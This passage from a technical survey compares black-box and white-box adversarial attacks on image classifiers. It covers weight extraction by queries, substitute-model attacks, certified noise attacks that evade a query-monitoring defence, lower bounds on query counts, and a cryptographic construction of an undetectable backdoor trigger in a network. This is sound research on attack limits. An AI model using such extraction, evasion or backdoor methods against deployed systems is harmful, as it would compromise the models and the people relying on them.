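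Croce and Hein found that a CIFAR-10 network trained with another method, TRADES, kept an accuracy of 59.43% after 5,000 queries of Square Attack and 53.08% after AutoAttack. In *RayS*, Square Attack left a TRADES network with 56.1% after up to 40,000 queries at the same ε. If both tests used the same network, as the similar accuracies without an attack suggest, eight times as many queries roughly halved the gap between Square Attack and AutoAttack, from about 6 points to 3. The second test used only 1,000 images, so its accuracy could easily be off by a point or two.

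Croce and Hein's results can also be compared across image sizes. In all three tests below, Square Attack was limited to 5,000 queries and the target models had standard adversarial training.

| Images | Numbers per image | No attack | After Square Attack | After AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ε = 0.3 | 784 | 98.53% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 3,072 | 87.14% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 9.1 points |
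| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 150,528 | 63.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 19.2 points |

The gap grows with image size, as expected if 5,000 queries are enough for a digit but too few for a large photograph. The comparison is rough because ε and the number of labels also change. On the digits, AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks were weaker than Square Attack, so the gap there looks smaller than it would with a stronger white-box attack.

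A more direct test would use the 5,000 ImageNet photographs and defended networks in *RobustBlack*. Researchers could run several unrelated black-box attacks, with and without robust surrogates, in separate runs limited to 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million queries. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots similar curves of accuracy against number of queries for eight CIFAR-10 networks and three score-based attacks, and the defended networks' accuracy falls as queries increase.

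If the curves on ImageNet rose to AutoAttack's rates, the present gap would come from small query budgets and weak methods. If very different attacks all levelled off at the same rate, far below AutoAttack's, a ceiling at that rate would be more plausible, although a new attack could still exceed it. Recording which images each attack fools would also help. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a similar approach for gradient-based attacks, a benchmark that combines the best results of all the attacks tested and scores each attack by how close it comes to them within a fixed number of computations. For black-box attacks, the same calculation would give a lower bound on each method's shortfall at every query budget.

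## Query attacks that come with a proof of success

Square Attack and RayS raised the best measured success rates for black-box attacks, but neither is guaranteed to succeed on an untested model. A proof that some query attack must succeed would establish a lower bound on the best possible black-box success rate without an experiment.

### Recovering the weights

An attacker can recover the weights of a linear classifier with d + 1 queries that return exact scores. ReLU networks, like those Tjeng and colleagues checked with their solver, are piecewise linear. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used this property to recover whole networks from their outputs in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*.

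A network with m hidden units in one layer and a single output score computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ) + c.

Unit j is off wherever wⱼ·x + bⱼ is negative and on wherever it is positive. As long as no unit switches, the slope of f stays constant. The attacker therefore looks for places where the slope changes:

1. Draw a random line through the space of inputs and measure the slope of f at two points on it. If the slopes differ, some unit switches in between. Halve the interval repeatedly to find a switching point x*.
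2. Estimate the gradient just before and just after x*. Only unit j changes state there, so the other units cancel and the difference between the gradients is aⱼwⱼ or −aⱼwⱼ.
3. Work out the bias from the fact that wⱼ·x* + bⱼ = 0.
4. Find the sign. Choose one input that raises the unit's value by 1 and one that lowers it by 1, leaving the other units unchanged. The true unit is off when its value is negative, so only the lowered input gives the same output as x*.
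5. Repeat for every unit, then solve a set of linear equations for the output weights.

Suppose one unit contributes 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the attacker finds the switching point (1, 1). The gradients on the two sides differ by (6, −3), so the bias that puts the switch at (1, 1) is −(6 − 3) = −3. The attacker records max(0, 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3), which equals the original for every input. With the wrong sign, the attacker would record max(0, −6x₁ + 3x₂ + 3), which is nonzero only where the original is zero.

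The attacker can't tell whether the factor of 3 originally stood inside or outside the unit, or in what order the units were stored. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists such ambiguities and notes that no black-box attack can resolve them. These ambiguities don't matter here because two networks with the same output everywhere also have the same gradients with respect to the input. An attacker with an exact copy can therefore do what a white-box attacker can. On a small network, they could run the solver of Tjeng and colleagues on the copy and find every adversarial example, so B* would equal V.

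Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 100,480 weights in under an hour. They used about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 4 × 10⁻⁸. The attacker makes these queries only once, so over 10,000 images they average 300 per image, while the standard ImageNet limit for Square Attack is 10,000 per image.

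### Deeper networks

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. But about half the units are off at any given point, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several points. Units in deeper layers also cause slope changes. The attacker can recognise a first-layer unit because all its switching points give the same weight vector, while a deeper unit's switching points give inconsistent ones. Numerical errors also grow with depth. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third until they added a method for refining the estimates.

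Finding the signs was the slowest part because, in general, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, or 2²⁵⁶ for a layer of 256 units. Canales-Martínez and colleagues avoided this by changing the input in a direction that moves one unit much more than the others. The change passes through that unit to the output only if the unit is on, so comparing many such changes reveals the sign. They found the signs of all 2,048 hidden units in a network with about 1.2 million weights in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

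That recovery was incomplete. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the test assumed the weights were known except for their signs, and that earlier methods could not recover weights beyond the third hidden layer. Their own attack recovers both weights and signs from queries, and they applied it to networks with eight hidden layers of eight units.

These attacks require the attacker to know the number and size of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on. If the guess is too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each surplus unit.

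| Attack | Network | Weights | Queries | Largest error of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Shen and colleagues | 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 | about 55,000 | 8.4 million | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Liu and colleagues | 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 8 | about 25,000 | 930 million | 0.04% of the output, on 74% of inputs |

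The number of queries per weight rises from 30 with one hidden layer to about 150 with two and 37,000 with eight. The methods differ, so depth may not explain the whole increase. The 74% in the last row is hard to interpret for an attack on photographs because it refers to inputs with values from −1,000 to 1,000, and photographs occupy a tiny part of that range. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width of a digit network to sixteen units, their attack stopped at the seventh hidden layer.

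### Recovery from labels

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) extended weight recovery to targets that return only a label. The attacker follows the boundary between two labels through the space of inputs. The boundary bends only where a unit switches, so the attacker uses the bends in place of the slope changes. The attack takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

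This requires the attacker to find bends for every unit. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) show in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that trained networks can contain units that are on for almost every input. The number of queries needed to see some of these units switch off grows exponentially with depth. A unit that never switches off causes no bend, and leaving it out introduces errors that stop the attack in later layers.

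Liu and colleagues study an attacker who sees exact scores. They consider such units harmless because a unit that is always on acts as a fixed linear map, which the attacker can absorb into the final layer. For label-only attacks, Ito and colleagues recover the missing weights from bends caused by the next layer. Their copy matches the target as long as the rarely switching units stay in their usual state, which should be enough for most adversarial examples.

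*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up label-only recovery by several orders of magnitude, in tests that included LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) also deals with convolutional networks.

### Why this does not yet reach large models

The score-based attacks rely on exact outputs, computed in 64-bit arithmetic, and on inputs that differ by tiny amounts. A service that rounds its scores to three decimals will usually hide a change of 0.0001. A service that accepts only 8-bit images limits pixel changes to steps of 1/255 of the pixel range, which are too coarse to locate a switching point precisely.

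The method also depends on the network's design. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assume fully connected layers without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. This includes convolutional layers, which are a special case of fully connected layers, but excludes ResNets, which have skip connections. The method does not work with smooth activation functions, which have no sharp switching points. It also does not cover transformers, because their attention layers multiply quantities computed from the input and so are not piecewise linear.

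Size is the remaining obstacle. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so even if the attack worked on it, it would need nearly 4 billion queries at 150 per weight, or almost a trillion at 37,000 per weight. These are rough extrapolations from very small networks.

None of these obstacles proves that recovery is impossible. Two older hardness results concern weaker attackers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest's 1993 theorem that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three units can fit a given list of inputs and outputs. NP-complete problems have no known efficient solution in general, but the theorem doesn't cover attackers who can choose the inputs, as a query attacker does. Carlini and colleagues mention a result that deep networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as depth increases. It applies to learners who receive only statistical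 averages over inputs, not answers to individual queries.

A proof that nobody can recover a model's weights would not establish a low limit on how often attacks succeed, because Square Attack fools undefended networks without the weights. Such a limit requires the errors themselves to be hard to find, as they are in cryptographic constructions of classifiers on which every efficient query attack fails.

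### Students trained on the target's answers

An attacker may need an accurate copy only in the small region around one image. Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, train a series of substitute networks, called students, for this purpose:

1. Query the target on a few images, including the one under attack, and record all class scores.
2. Train a student to reproduce those scores.
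3. Run projected gradient descent on the student to find altered images within the budget that fool it.
4. Send them to the target. Add its answers to the training data and train the next student.

Every failed attempt therefore corrects the student at the point where it misled the attacker. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that after finitely many rounds the attack finds an image that fools the target too. They assume that the attack on the student always succeeds, that the difference between student and target changes by at most β per unit of distance, and that every student reproduces the recorded scores to within ε/4. Here ε is a small tolerance on the scores, not the perturbation budget.

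The proof relies on the altered images all lying in a bounded region around the original. An endless sequence of points in such a region must contain points that are arbitrarily close together, so eventually a new altered image lies within ε/4β of an earlier one. The student has already learned the target's scores at the earlier image, and the difference between the two networks can change by at most ε/4 between the two images. The student and target therefore nearly agree on the new image too, so the new image, which fools the student, also fools the target.

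Near agreement is enough only if the student scores the wrong label clearly above every other label. The proof requires an ε smaller than half that margin, but ε has to be fixed before the first student is trained. If the margin can shrink towards zero from one student to the next, the argument fails.

The theorem also gives no number of rounds. One can get a number by counting how many points fit into a ball of radius r, in d dimensions, if each is at least s away from all the others. There can be at most

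(1 + 2r/s)ᵈ.

This limits the number of rounds before two altered images come close enough, where r is the perturbation budget and s = ε/4β. Even if s is as large as r, the limit for a CIFAR-10 photograph is 3³⁰⁷², a number with 1,466 digits. The guarantee is then no more useful than the one for trying every possible image.

In practice, the attack found its first adversarial example against a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 after an average of 32.8 queries, at a perturbation budget of 0.05. Lukyanov and colleagues list 368 queries for Square Attack and 3,578 for natural evolution strategies at a budget of 0.1. The averages cover only successful attacks, and the new attack's figure comes from 30 runs.

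The theorem doesn't explain this speed. It requires students with enough capacity to match the target, but the best student was a small convolutional network. A ResNet-18 student needed 530 queries and a ResNet-34 student needed 4,160. The small student also failed completely when the attacker started with only five images and tried five altered ones per round. Lukyanov and colleagues say their proof would need significant changes to cover targets that return only labels.

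### Noise with a certified success rate

*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (first posted in 2023) describes an attack that uses labels alone and has a different guarantee, which covers randomly generated images. The attacker searches for an image x′ such that adding random noise to it produces an image that fools the target with probability at least p. The attacker can then generate as many of these noisy images as they like without checking them first.

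To test a cloud, the attacker normally sends 50 random members to the target and counts the errors. A standard statistical formula turns the count into a lower limit on the success probability. If all 50 members fool the target, the attacker can be 95% confident that the true probability is at least 94%. Certifying 99% would take 299 successes in a row, and certifying 99.9% would take 2,995. Most of the experiments aimed to certify a success probability of only 10%, which takes 10 errors out of 50 at the same confidence. An attacker who tests many clouds and keeps the first to pass needs a higher confidence level, because each test is another chance to pass by luck.

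The first successful cloud is often far from the original image, so the attacker then moves it closer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a test has certified a success probability q, the guarantee of at least p still holds after any shift of Euclidean length up to

σ · [Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. With σ = 0.025, q = 94% and p = 10%, the attacker may move the cloud by about 0.07 without another query. They then test the new cloud and move it again.

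Against a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the attack reduced accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4%, using an average of 148 queries per photograph. But the perturbations were large, with an average Euclidean length of 13.7. *RobustBlack* allowed each color value to change by at most 4/255, which limits the length to 6.1 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack's random noise alone typically exceeds that limit, with a length of 9.7 at σ = 0.025. The certificate therefore gives no lower limit on the ceiling at the *RobustBlack* budget, where the gap on defended networks is largest.

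The attacker's search for a suitable cloud can also fail. With stronger noise (σ = 0.25) and p = 90%, it succeeded for 91% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.6% of ImageNet images. The average perturbation on ImageNet had a length of 87, which corresponds to changing every pixel value by more than a fifth of its range.

On a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with TRADES, the certified attack reduced accuracy to 21.2% after 548 queries. Square Attack reduced it to 5.7% after 854, with perturbations of similar length. The certificate has more practical value when the defender monitors or randomises queries. Blacklight, a defence that flags series of similar queries, detected nearly every run of the ordinary attacks but none of the certified ones, whose queries all contain fresh noise. When a defender added noise to the inputs, the average success rate of ordinary attacks on ImageNet fell from 69%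 to 25%, while that of the certified attacks stayed at 99%.

### Inputs with independent coordinates

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that a polynomial-time attack with query access succeeds against any classifier under two conditions. The inputs must come from a product distribution, in which each of the n coordinates is random and independent of the others, such as images in which each pixel is set by a separate coin toss. The classifier must also make errors on some fixed share of inputs before any attack. The attacker can then turn almost any input into an error by changing on the order of √n coordinates.

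Errors this close must exist because of a property called concentration of measure. Let D(x) be the smallest number of coordinates one has to change in x to reach an error. Changing one coordinate changes D by at most 1. When the coordinates are independent, such a quantity rarely strays from its average by more than a few times √n. But D is zero on every input that the classifier already gets wrong, so the average cannot be large either. If the initial error rate is μ, all but a share γ of inputs satisfy

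D(x) ≤ √(n/2) · [√ln(1/μ) + √ln(1/γ)].

When μ and γ are both 1%, the right side is about 3√n. That is 85 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, or about 1,180 (less than 1%) of the 150,528 numbers that encode a colour photograph.

This inequality shows only that the errors exist. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give an efficient way to find them. Their attack goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it fills in the remaining coordinates at random many times and queries the classifier to estimate how likely an error is. It changes the coordinate if doing so raises the probability of an error enough. The attacker also needs to know the correct label of each altered input to recognise an error.

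Pixels in real images are far from independent, so both halves of the argument fail. Randomly filling in the second half of a photograph produces static, and the classifier's answers on static reveal little about real photographs. Errors are also no longer guaranteed to be close. Suppose that 1% of images are entirely white, the rest are entirely black, and the classifier errs only on the white ones. A black image is then n pixel changes away from the nearest error. Real images are far less extreme, but applying the theorem to them would require a similar concentration result for their distribution.

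The perturbation also differs in kind from those in the experiments. The attacker may change a pixel from black to white, which a small ℓ∞ budget forbids, as long as few pixels change. When the theorem's conditions hold, V and B* both approach 100% for a large enough multiple of √n changes, so an attacker without access to the weights does almost as well as one with access. If every efficient query attack fails on a classifier, then its inputs must be dependent, its initial error rate must be very low, or the perturbation budget must be tighter.

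## A lower bound on the number of queries

A proof that an attack succeeds shows that a certain number of queries is enough. Proving a limit on black-box attacks requires a theorem that no attack can succeed with fewer than some number of queries. Głuch and Urbanke presented theorems of this kind at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021.

### What the attacker has to produce

In this setting, the classifier f assigns each input one of two labels, and a query returns that label. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or any random numbers used in training. An attacker who also knew these could train an exact copy of the model and would need no queries.

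The attacker may choose each query in the light of earlier answers. After at most q queries it has to stop and output a perturbation rule p, which moves every possible input x to a point p(x) at most ε away in Euclidean distance. The rule's success rate is

P[f(p(x)) ≠ h(x)].

A white-box attacker with unlimited computing power reaches the true vulnerability V. Głuch and Urbanke define the query complexity as the smallest number of queries q with which some attacker reaches at least V/2 with probability 0.99 over the random choice of training set. For example, if V is 80%, any attacker with fewer than q queries reaches less than 40% on more than 1% of training sets.

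### Counting the possible rules

A yes-or-no answer has two values, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers. An attacker that does not act at random outputs one rule for each sequence, and so has at most 2^q rules to choose from. Let s be the largest share of training sets for which any single rule reaches V/2. The attacker then succeeds on a share of at most 2^q · s, and to succeed with probability 1 − κ it needs

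q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

This is Theorem 1 in Głuch and Urbanke. They prove it with entropy, but a counting argument gives the same formula. For example, if no rule works for more than 1% of training sets, three queries allow eight rules and success on at most 8% of training sets. Success on 99% takes at least seven queries. Below the bound, each query removed halves the attacker's maximum chance of success.

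The bound is high when different training sets lead to errors in very different places, and zero when one rule works for nearly all of them. A transfer attack can provide such a rule without any queries. For instance, Bose and colleagues trained a generator that fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 87.0% of images, which must be more than V/2. If the generator did equally well on retrained copies of that network, the network's query complexity would be zero.

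The minimum number of queries also depends on the type of feedback. With a thousand possible labels, q queries can produce 1,000^q sequences of answers, which cuts the bound to about a tenth. Exact scores can reveal far more per query. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a similar bound for language models, in which the number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks.

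### Nearest neighbours on two parallel lines

Applying Theorem 1 requires showing that s is small for a particular learning algorithm. Głuch and Urbanke do this for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. The inputs lie on two parallel line segments in the plane. Each segment has length m and its own label, and the segments are a distance z apart. There are about 2m training points, so neighbouring points on a segment are on average 1 apart. The attacker may move an input by z/10.

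The classifier errs where a segment happens to have a long gap between training points. An input that the attacker moves straight towards the other segment ends up 0.9z from that segment and 0.1z from its own. Its nearest training point can then be on the other segment only if every training point on its own segment is at least √(0.81 − 0.01) · z ≈ 0.89z to either side. The attacker can therefore exploit only gaps at least about 1.79z long.

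The positions of these gaps are random, and a query near one gap reveals almost nothing about the others. The probability that a rule fitting the gaps of one training set also fits those of another shrinks exponentially with m. The logarithm in Theorem 1 turns this into a number of queries proportional to m, so the attacker needs more queries as the amount of training data grows.

A linear separator trained on the same data is much easier to attack. Its boundary is a straight line, so an attacker needs only two points on it, which two binary searches can find. Twenty queries in total locate both points to within a thousandth of the range searched, however large m is. Głuch and Urbanke argue this informally rather than as a theorem. A support vector machine, which puts the line midway between the segments, would have no adversarial examples at this budget once m is large.

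The nearest-neighbour theorem, however, covers only attackers who must reach a larger share of V than the V/2 target requires, and in the proof this share is always above three quarters. When z is 2 and m is very large, the distribution of gap lengths implies that V is at most about 3.2%. An attacker who makes no queries and moves every input straight across causes errors on about 2.3%, or more than 70% of V. At z = 10 the same rule still reaches more than half of V, although V is then only about three in a hundred million. The query complexity for the V/2 target is therefore zero in both cases. The attacker needs queries only for the remaining inputs, which lie just outside the middle of a gap and have to move diagonally to reach an error.

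### Quadratic networks on two spheres

In the other worked case, half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and half on a sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier that has to tell them apart is a quadratic network, with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, and it errs where the ellipsoid passes inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. Głuch and Urbanke cite experiments by Gilmer and colleagues with d = 500 and a million training examples. The network's estimated error was about 10⁻²⁰, yet its adversarial risk was about one half with perturbations of length 0.18.

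The task is unchanged by rotation, so the attacker doesn't know in advance in which directions the ellipsoid is too long or too short. To get a provable bound, Głuch and Urbanke replace the network's errors with a simpler set, a single cap covering 1% of one sphere and centred on a random direction. In high dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to any plane through its centre. On the inner sphere, the edge of a 1% cap is therefore only about 2.3/√d from the plane that divides the sphere in half, and a perturbation of that length can move half the sphere into the cap.

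A nearly optimal rule for one cap must push almost all of that half towards it. If a second cap's direction is between 88.2° and 91.8° from the first, the two halves overlap, and part of the overlap cannot reach any point that belongs to both caps, so no rule is nearly optimal for both. Almost all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are this close to a right angle. The share s therefore shrinks exponentially with d, and the bound grows in proportion to d.

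An attacker can reach V/2 with probability 0.99 using a number of queries proportional to d. It queries random points from both spheres, averages the misclassified ones, and shifts every input in the direction of that average. But the lower bound applies to attackers that must come close to V, so the two results do not prove that reaching V/2 takes on the order of d queries.

The table lists what Głuch and Urbanke prove for the spheres and what they leave open.

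| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One cap: coming close to V takes at least order d queries | Proved |
| One cap: order d queries are enough for V/2 | Proved |
| k caps in independent directions: at least order d queries | Depends on an unproved conjecture |
| k caps in a given arrangement: at least order d/k queries | Depends on the same conjecture |
| The real network is at least as hard to attack as these caps | Conjectured |
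| Order d² queries are enough against the real network | Expected, not proved |

The d² estimate comes from the number of parameters needed to describe an ellipsoid, which is 125,250 for d = 500. If the estimate and the conjectures are both right, the number of queries needed for the network is between order d and order d².

### A bound that grows with accuracy

Theorem 4 applies to any learning algorithm that meets three conditions. With probability at least 0.99, the trained classifier's ordinary error is at most δ. With probability at least 0.99, its adversarial risk is at least η. And for every point within ε of the data, the probability that a randomly trained classifier gets it wrong is at most C·δ, where C is a constant. The query complexity is then at least

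log₂(η / (3Cδ)).

The proof starts with a rule, fixed in advance, that moves each input to some point near the data. The classifier errs at such a point with probability at most Cδ, so the rule's average success rate over training sets is at most about Cδ. Its success rate can therefore reach η/2 for at most a fraction 2Cδ/η of training sets. Using this fraction as s in Theorem 1 gives the formula, with a 3 in place of the 2 to account for the exceptions that the conditions allow.

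The table shows the bound for η = 0.5 and C = 1, rounded up to whole queries.

| Ordinary error δ | Fewest queries |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 0.01% | 11 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 64 |
| 10⁻³⁰² | 1,001 |

The row with 64 queries uses the error and adversarial risk from the sphere experiments. C is set to 1 only for illustration, which means that points near the data are no more likely to be misclassified than a typical input. Głuch and Urbanke assume that some constant C exists for quadratic networks but don't give its value. Setting C to 1,000 would lower every bound by about ten queries.

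Sixty-four queries are very few. Rossi (2022), in *DeltaBound Attack*, counts anything up to 1,000 queries as a low budget for a label-only attack on a single input. According to *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), nobody had previously studied label-only attacks with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) allowed up to 30,000 to find a barely visible change that fooled a classifier made of decision trees. These budgets are for one input, whereas the 64 queries are a total for the whole distribution. An attacker who makes 1,000 queries on one image uses more than 15 times that total. The theorem does not show that 64 queries are enough, but it does not rule out any attack with a realistic budget.

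For ordinary image classifiers the bound is weaker still, because transfer attacks force C to be large. If a rule built without queries succeeds on 10% of inputs on average, then Cδ must be at least 10%, however accurate the classifier is on ordinary images. With η = 0.5, the theorem's lower bound is then at most one query. The theorem can give a substantial bound only where transfer attacks built without queries almost always fail.

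### One rule for all inputs or a new search for each

Even a much larger bound would not apply to attacks such as Square Attack and RayS, because they run a new search for each image and never have to fix one rule for all images. Głuch and Urbanke modelled their definition on an attack that uses queries to train a surrogate and then relies on the surrogate alone. They describe the number of queries needed for a given input as a separate question, also worth studying.

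The two questions can have very different answers for the same classifier. In the nearest-neighbour example, an attacker with one particular input can try a few dozen positions within z/10 and keep any that the classifier gets wrong. Only nearby training points affect the classifier's output at these positions, so the number worth trying does not depend on m. Finding a nearly optimal rule for all inputs takes a number of queries proportional to m, because the rule has to include every gap in advance. The theorem therefore allows the ceiling B* to be close to V for an attacker who can make a few dozen queries per input.

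Research on single inputs is older. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) consider a spammer who wants to change a message as little as possible to get it past a filter that returns only a label. They assume that either the blocked or the accepted messages form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

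Suppose the blocked region is convex and the spammer's budget limits the sum of the changes to all d features (the ℓ₁ norm). The messages within the budget then form a shape with 2d corners. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything between them, because the blocked region is convex. So 2d queries are enough to tell whether the budget is large enough, and a binary search over budgets finds the smallest one that works. Nelson and colleagues give faster methods that find a nearly minimal change without reconstructing the filter's boundary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) proves that every method needs at least d queries for one input in the worst case.

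With a Euclidean budget, the allowed messages form a ball, which has no corners to check. Nelson and colleagues show that the worst-case number of queries then grows exponentially with d. To see why, suppose a filter accepts every message more than a distance of 1 from the spammer's message. Within that distance, it accepts only messages beyond a flat cut, which is 0.5 away from the spammer's message in an unknown direction. The spammer's budget is just under 1.

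Within this budget, the filter can accept a message only if the change points within 60° of the cut's direction. For d = 784, fewer than one in 10⁵⁰ directions is that close. Queries outside the ball don't help, because the filter accepts everything there wherever the cut is. The spammer therefore has no realistic chance with any feasible number of label queries, however much computing power they have, but someone who can read the cut's direction from the filter's parameters succeeds immediately. For this input V is 100% and B* is practically zero, so a difference in access can cause a large gap for an attack on a single input.

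This filter is artificial, and the gap depends on the type of feedback. If the filter returned the distance to the cut as a score, d + 1 queries would reveal the direction, as they do for a linear classifier.

### Attackers who must find every error

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) also lets the attacker make new queries for each input. The attacker receives a list of n inputs and can query a classifier from a known class. A perfect attacker finds an adversarial example for every input on the list that has one, whichever classifier in the class it faces. Because an attacker that succeeds on 99% of those inputs is not perfect, a proof that perfect attackers need too many queries is compatible with a black-box ceiling of 99% of V.

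For straight-line classifiers in the plane, whether label queries can perfectly measure adversarial loss depends on the shape of the region of permitted changes. If the region is a diamond around the input, as it is under the ℓ₁ norm, five queries are enough, one for the input and one for each corner. If it is a circle, Ashtiani and colleagues prove that label queries cannot reliably measure the loss, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the circle that contains none of the points queried.

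Only borderline inputs cause this difficulty. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the tester accepts errors up to 1.01 away from the input. A polygon with 23 corners fits between the two circles, and any line that cuts the inner circle also cuts off at least one corner, so 24 queries per input are enough. Some classes of classifiers remain impossible to test even with this tolerance. For example, if a classifier gives one label to a single point of the plane and the other label to everything else, no finite number of queries is guaranteed to find that point.

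Ashtiani and colleagues also connect attacks with the amount of data needed to train a robust classifier. Suppose a perfect attacker needs only a fixed number of queries per input and queries only points within the budget. A learner can then add the points that the attacker would query to the training data. Any classifier in the class that labels all these points correctly is also robust on the training inputs, because the perfect attacker would find no adversarial examples for it. Robust training then needs little more data than ordinary training, provided that some classifier in the class makes no errors within the budget and some other conditions hold.

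Equivalently, no such perfect and efficient attacker exists where robust training takes far more data. Ashtiani and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign for defenders, since the errors that are hard to train away would also be hard to find. Their theorem does not settle whether an imperfect attacker could find most of these errors with few queries.

Later work on related questions does not appear to have tightened Głuch and Urbanke's bounds. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), for example, studies how much data a defender needs to learn to resist an attacker with a given perturbation budget.

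### Adding randomness to a finished classifier

If unpredictable errors make a classifier harder to attack, a defender can add unpredictability on purpose. Głuch and Urbanke restate an earlier result of theirs as a defence that works on top of any two-label classifier. It combines randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an input, with a random division of the input space into regions. The exact position of the decision boundary then depends on random numbers that the attacker doesn't have. The defence at most doubles the classifier's ordinary error. If r is the distance between the two classes, the query complexity for perturbations of length ε′ is at least on the order of

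r / (√d · ε′).

They hope for a stronger defence with a bound that grows exponentially with d, which they say would arguably solve the problem of adversarial robustness. The present bound is much weaker. For the two spheres with d = 500, r is 0.3. If the unspecified constant in the bound is 1, the bound guarantees a thousand queries only for perturbations no longer than about 0.000013, roughly 13,000 times shorter than the perturbations of 0.18 that fooled the undefended network on half of its inputs. At 0.18 the formula gives less than one query.

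## A classifier whose errors only its weights reveal

The filter with a hidden cut resists label queries, but an attacker who sees scores can defeat it. A developer can use cryptography to create a gap between black-box and white-box attacks that remains even when the attacker sees scores. The developer takes an accurate classifier and adds errors that anyone with the weights can find in one step. An attacker without the weights has almost no chance of finding an error, even with a billion queries that each return every class score.

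### The construction

The construction starts with a classifier f₀ for 8-bit images, whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The lowest-order bit of a value records whether it is odd or even, so flipping that bit changes the value by one level, for example from 200 to 201. The lowest-order bits of 64 chosen pixels form the tag, t, and the rest of the image is r.

The developer also needs a pseudorandom function, a standard cryptographic tool. It combines a secret key K, here 128 random bits, with the input r to give a 64-bit output F_K(r). Anyone who has the key can compute the output quickly. Without the key, no efficient method can distinguish the outputs from random bits. The new classifier is

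f(x) = f₀(x) if t ≠ F_K(r), and some other label if t = F_K(r).

The key is part of the network's weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a neural network can reproduce any circuit of simple logic gates with no more layers than the circuit has. One part of the network can therefore compute F_K(r), another can compare it with the tag, and a third can choose the label.

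An ordinary image has the correct tag with probability about 1 in 2⁶⁴, or 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so f is exactly as accurate as f₀ in any realistic test.

A white-box attacker runs the network on an image, reads the 64 bits of F_K(r) from inside the network, and copies them into the image's tag. About half the bits already match, so the attacker changes about 32 pixels by one level each. These changes don't affect r, so the new tag is correct and f gives a different label from f₀. That label is wrong if f₀ labels the altered image correctly.

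### Why queries do not help

Suppose the black-box attacker knows f₀'s weights, which pixels hold the tag, and everything else except the key. When the tag is wrong, f returns exactly the same scores as f₀, which the attacker can compute without a query. Each query therefore reveals only whether one guess at a tag was right.

The first step in bounding the attacker's chances is to replace F_K with a truly random function, which gives every r its own random 64-bit tag. Each new guess is right with probability 1/2⁶⁴, and wrong guesses for one r reveal nothing about the tag of another. Repeated guesses for the same r rule out only one value at a time, so they don't change the overall bound. After q queries and a final submission, the probability that any guess was right is at most (q + 1)/2⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for a billion queries.

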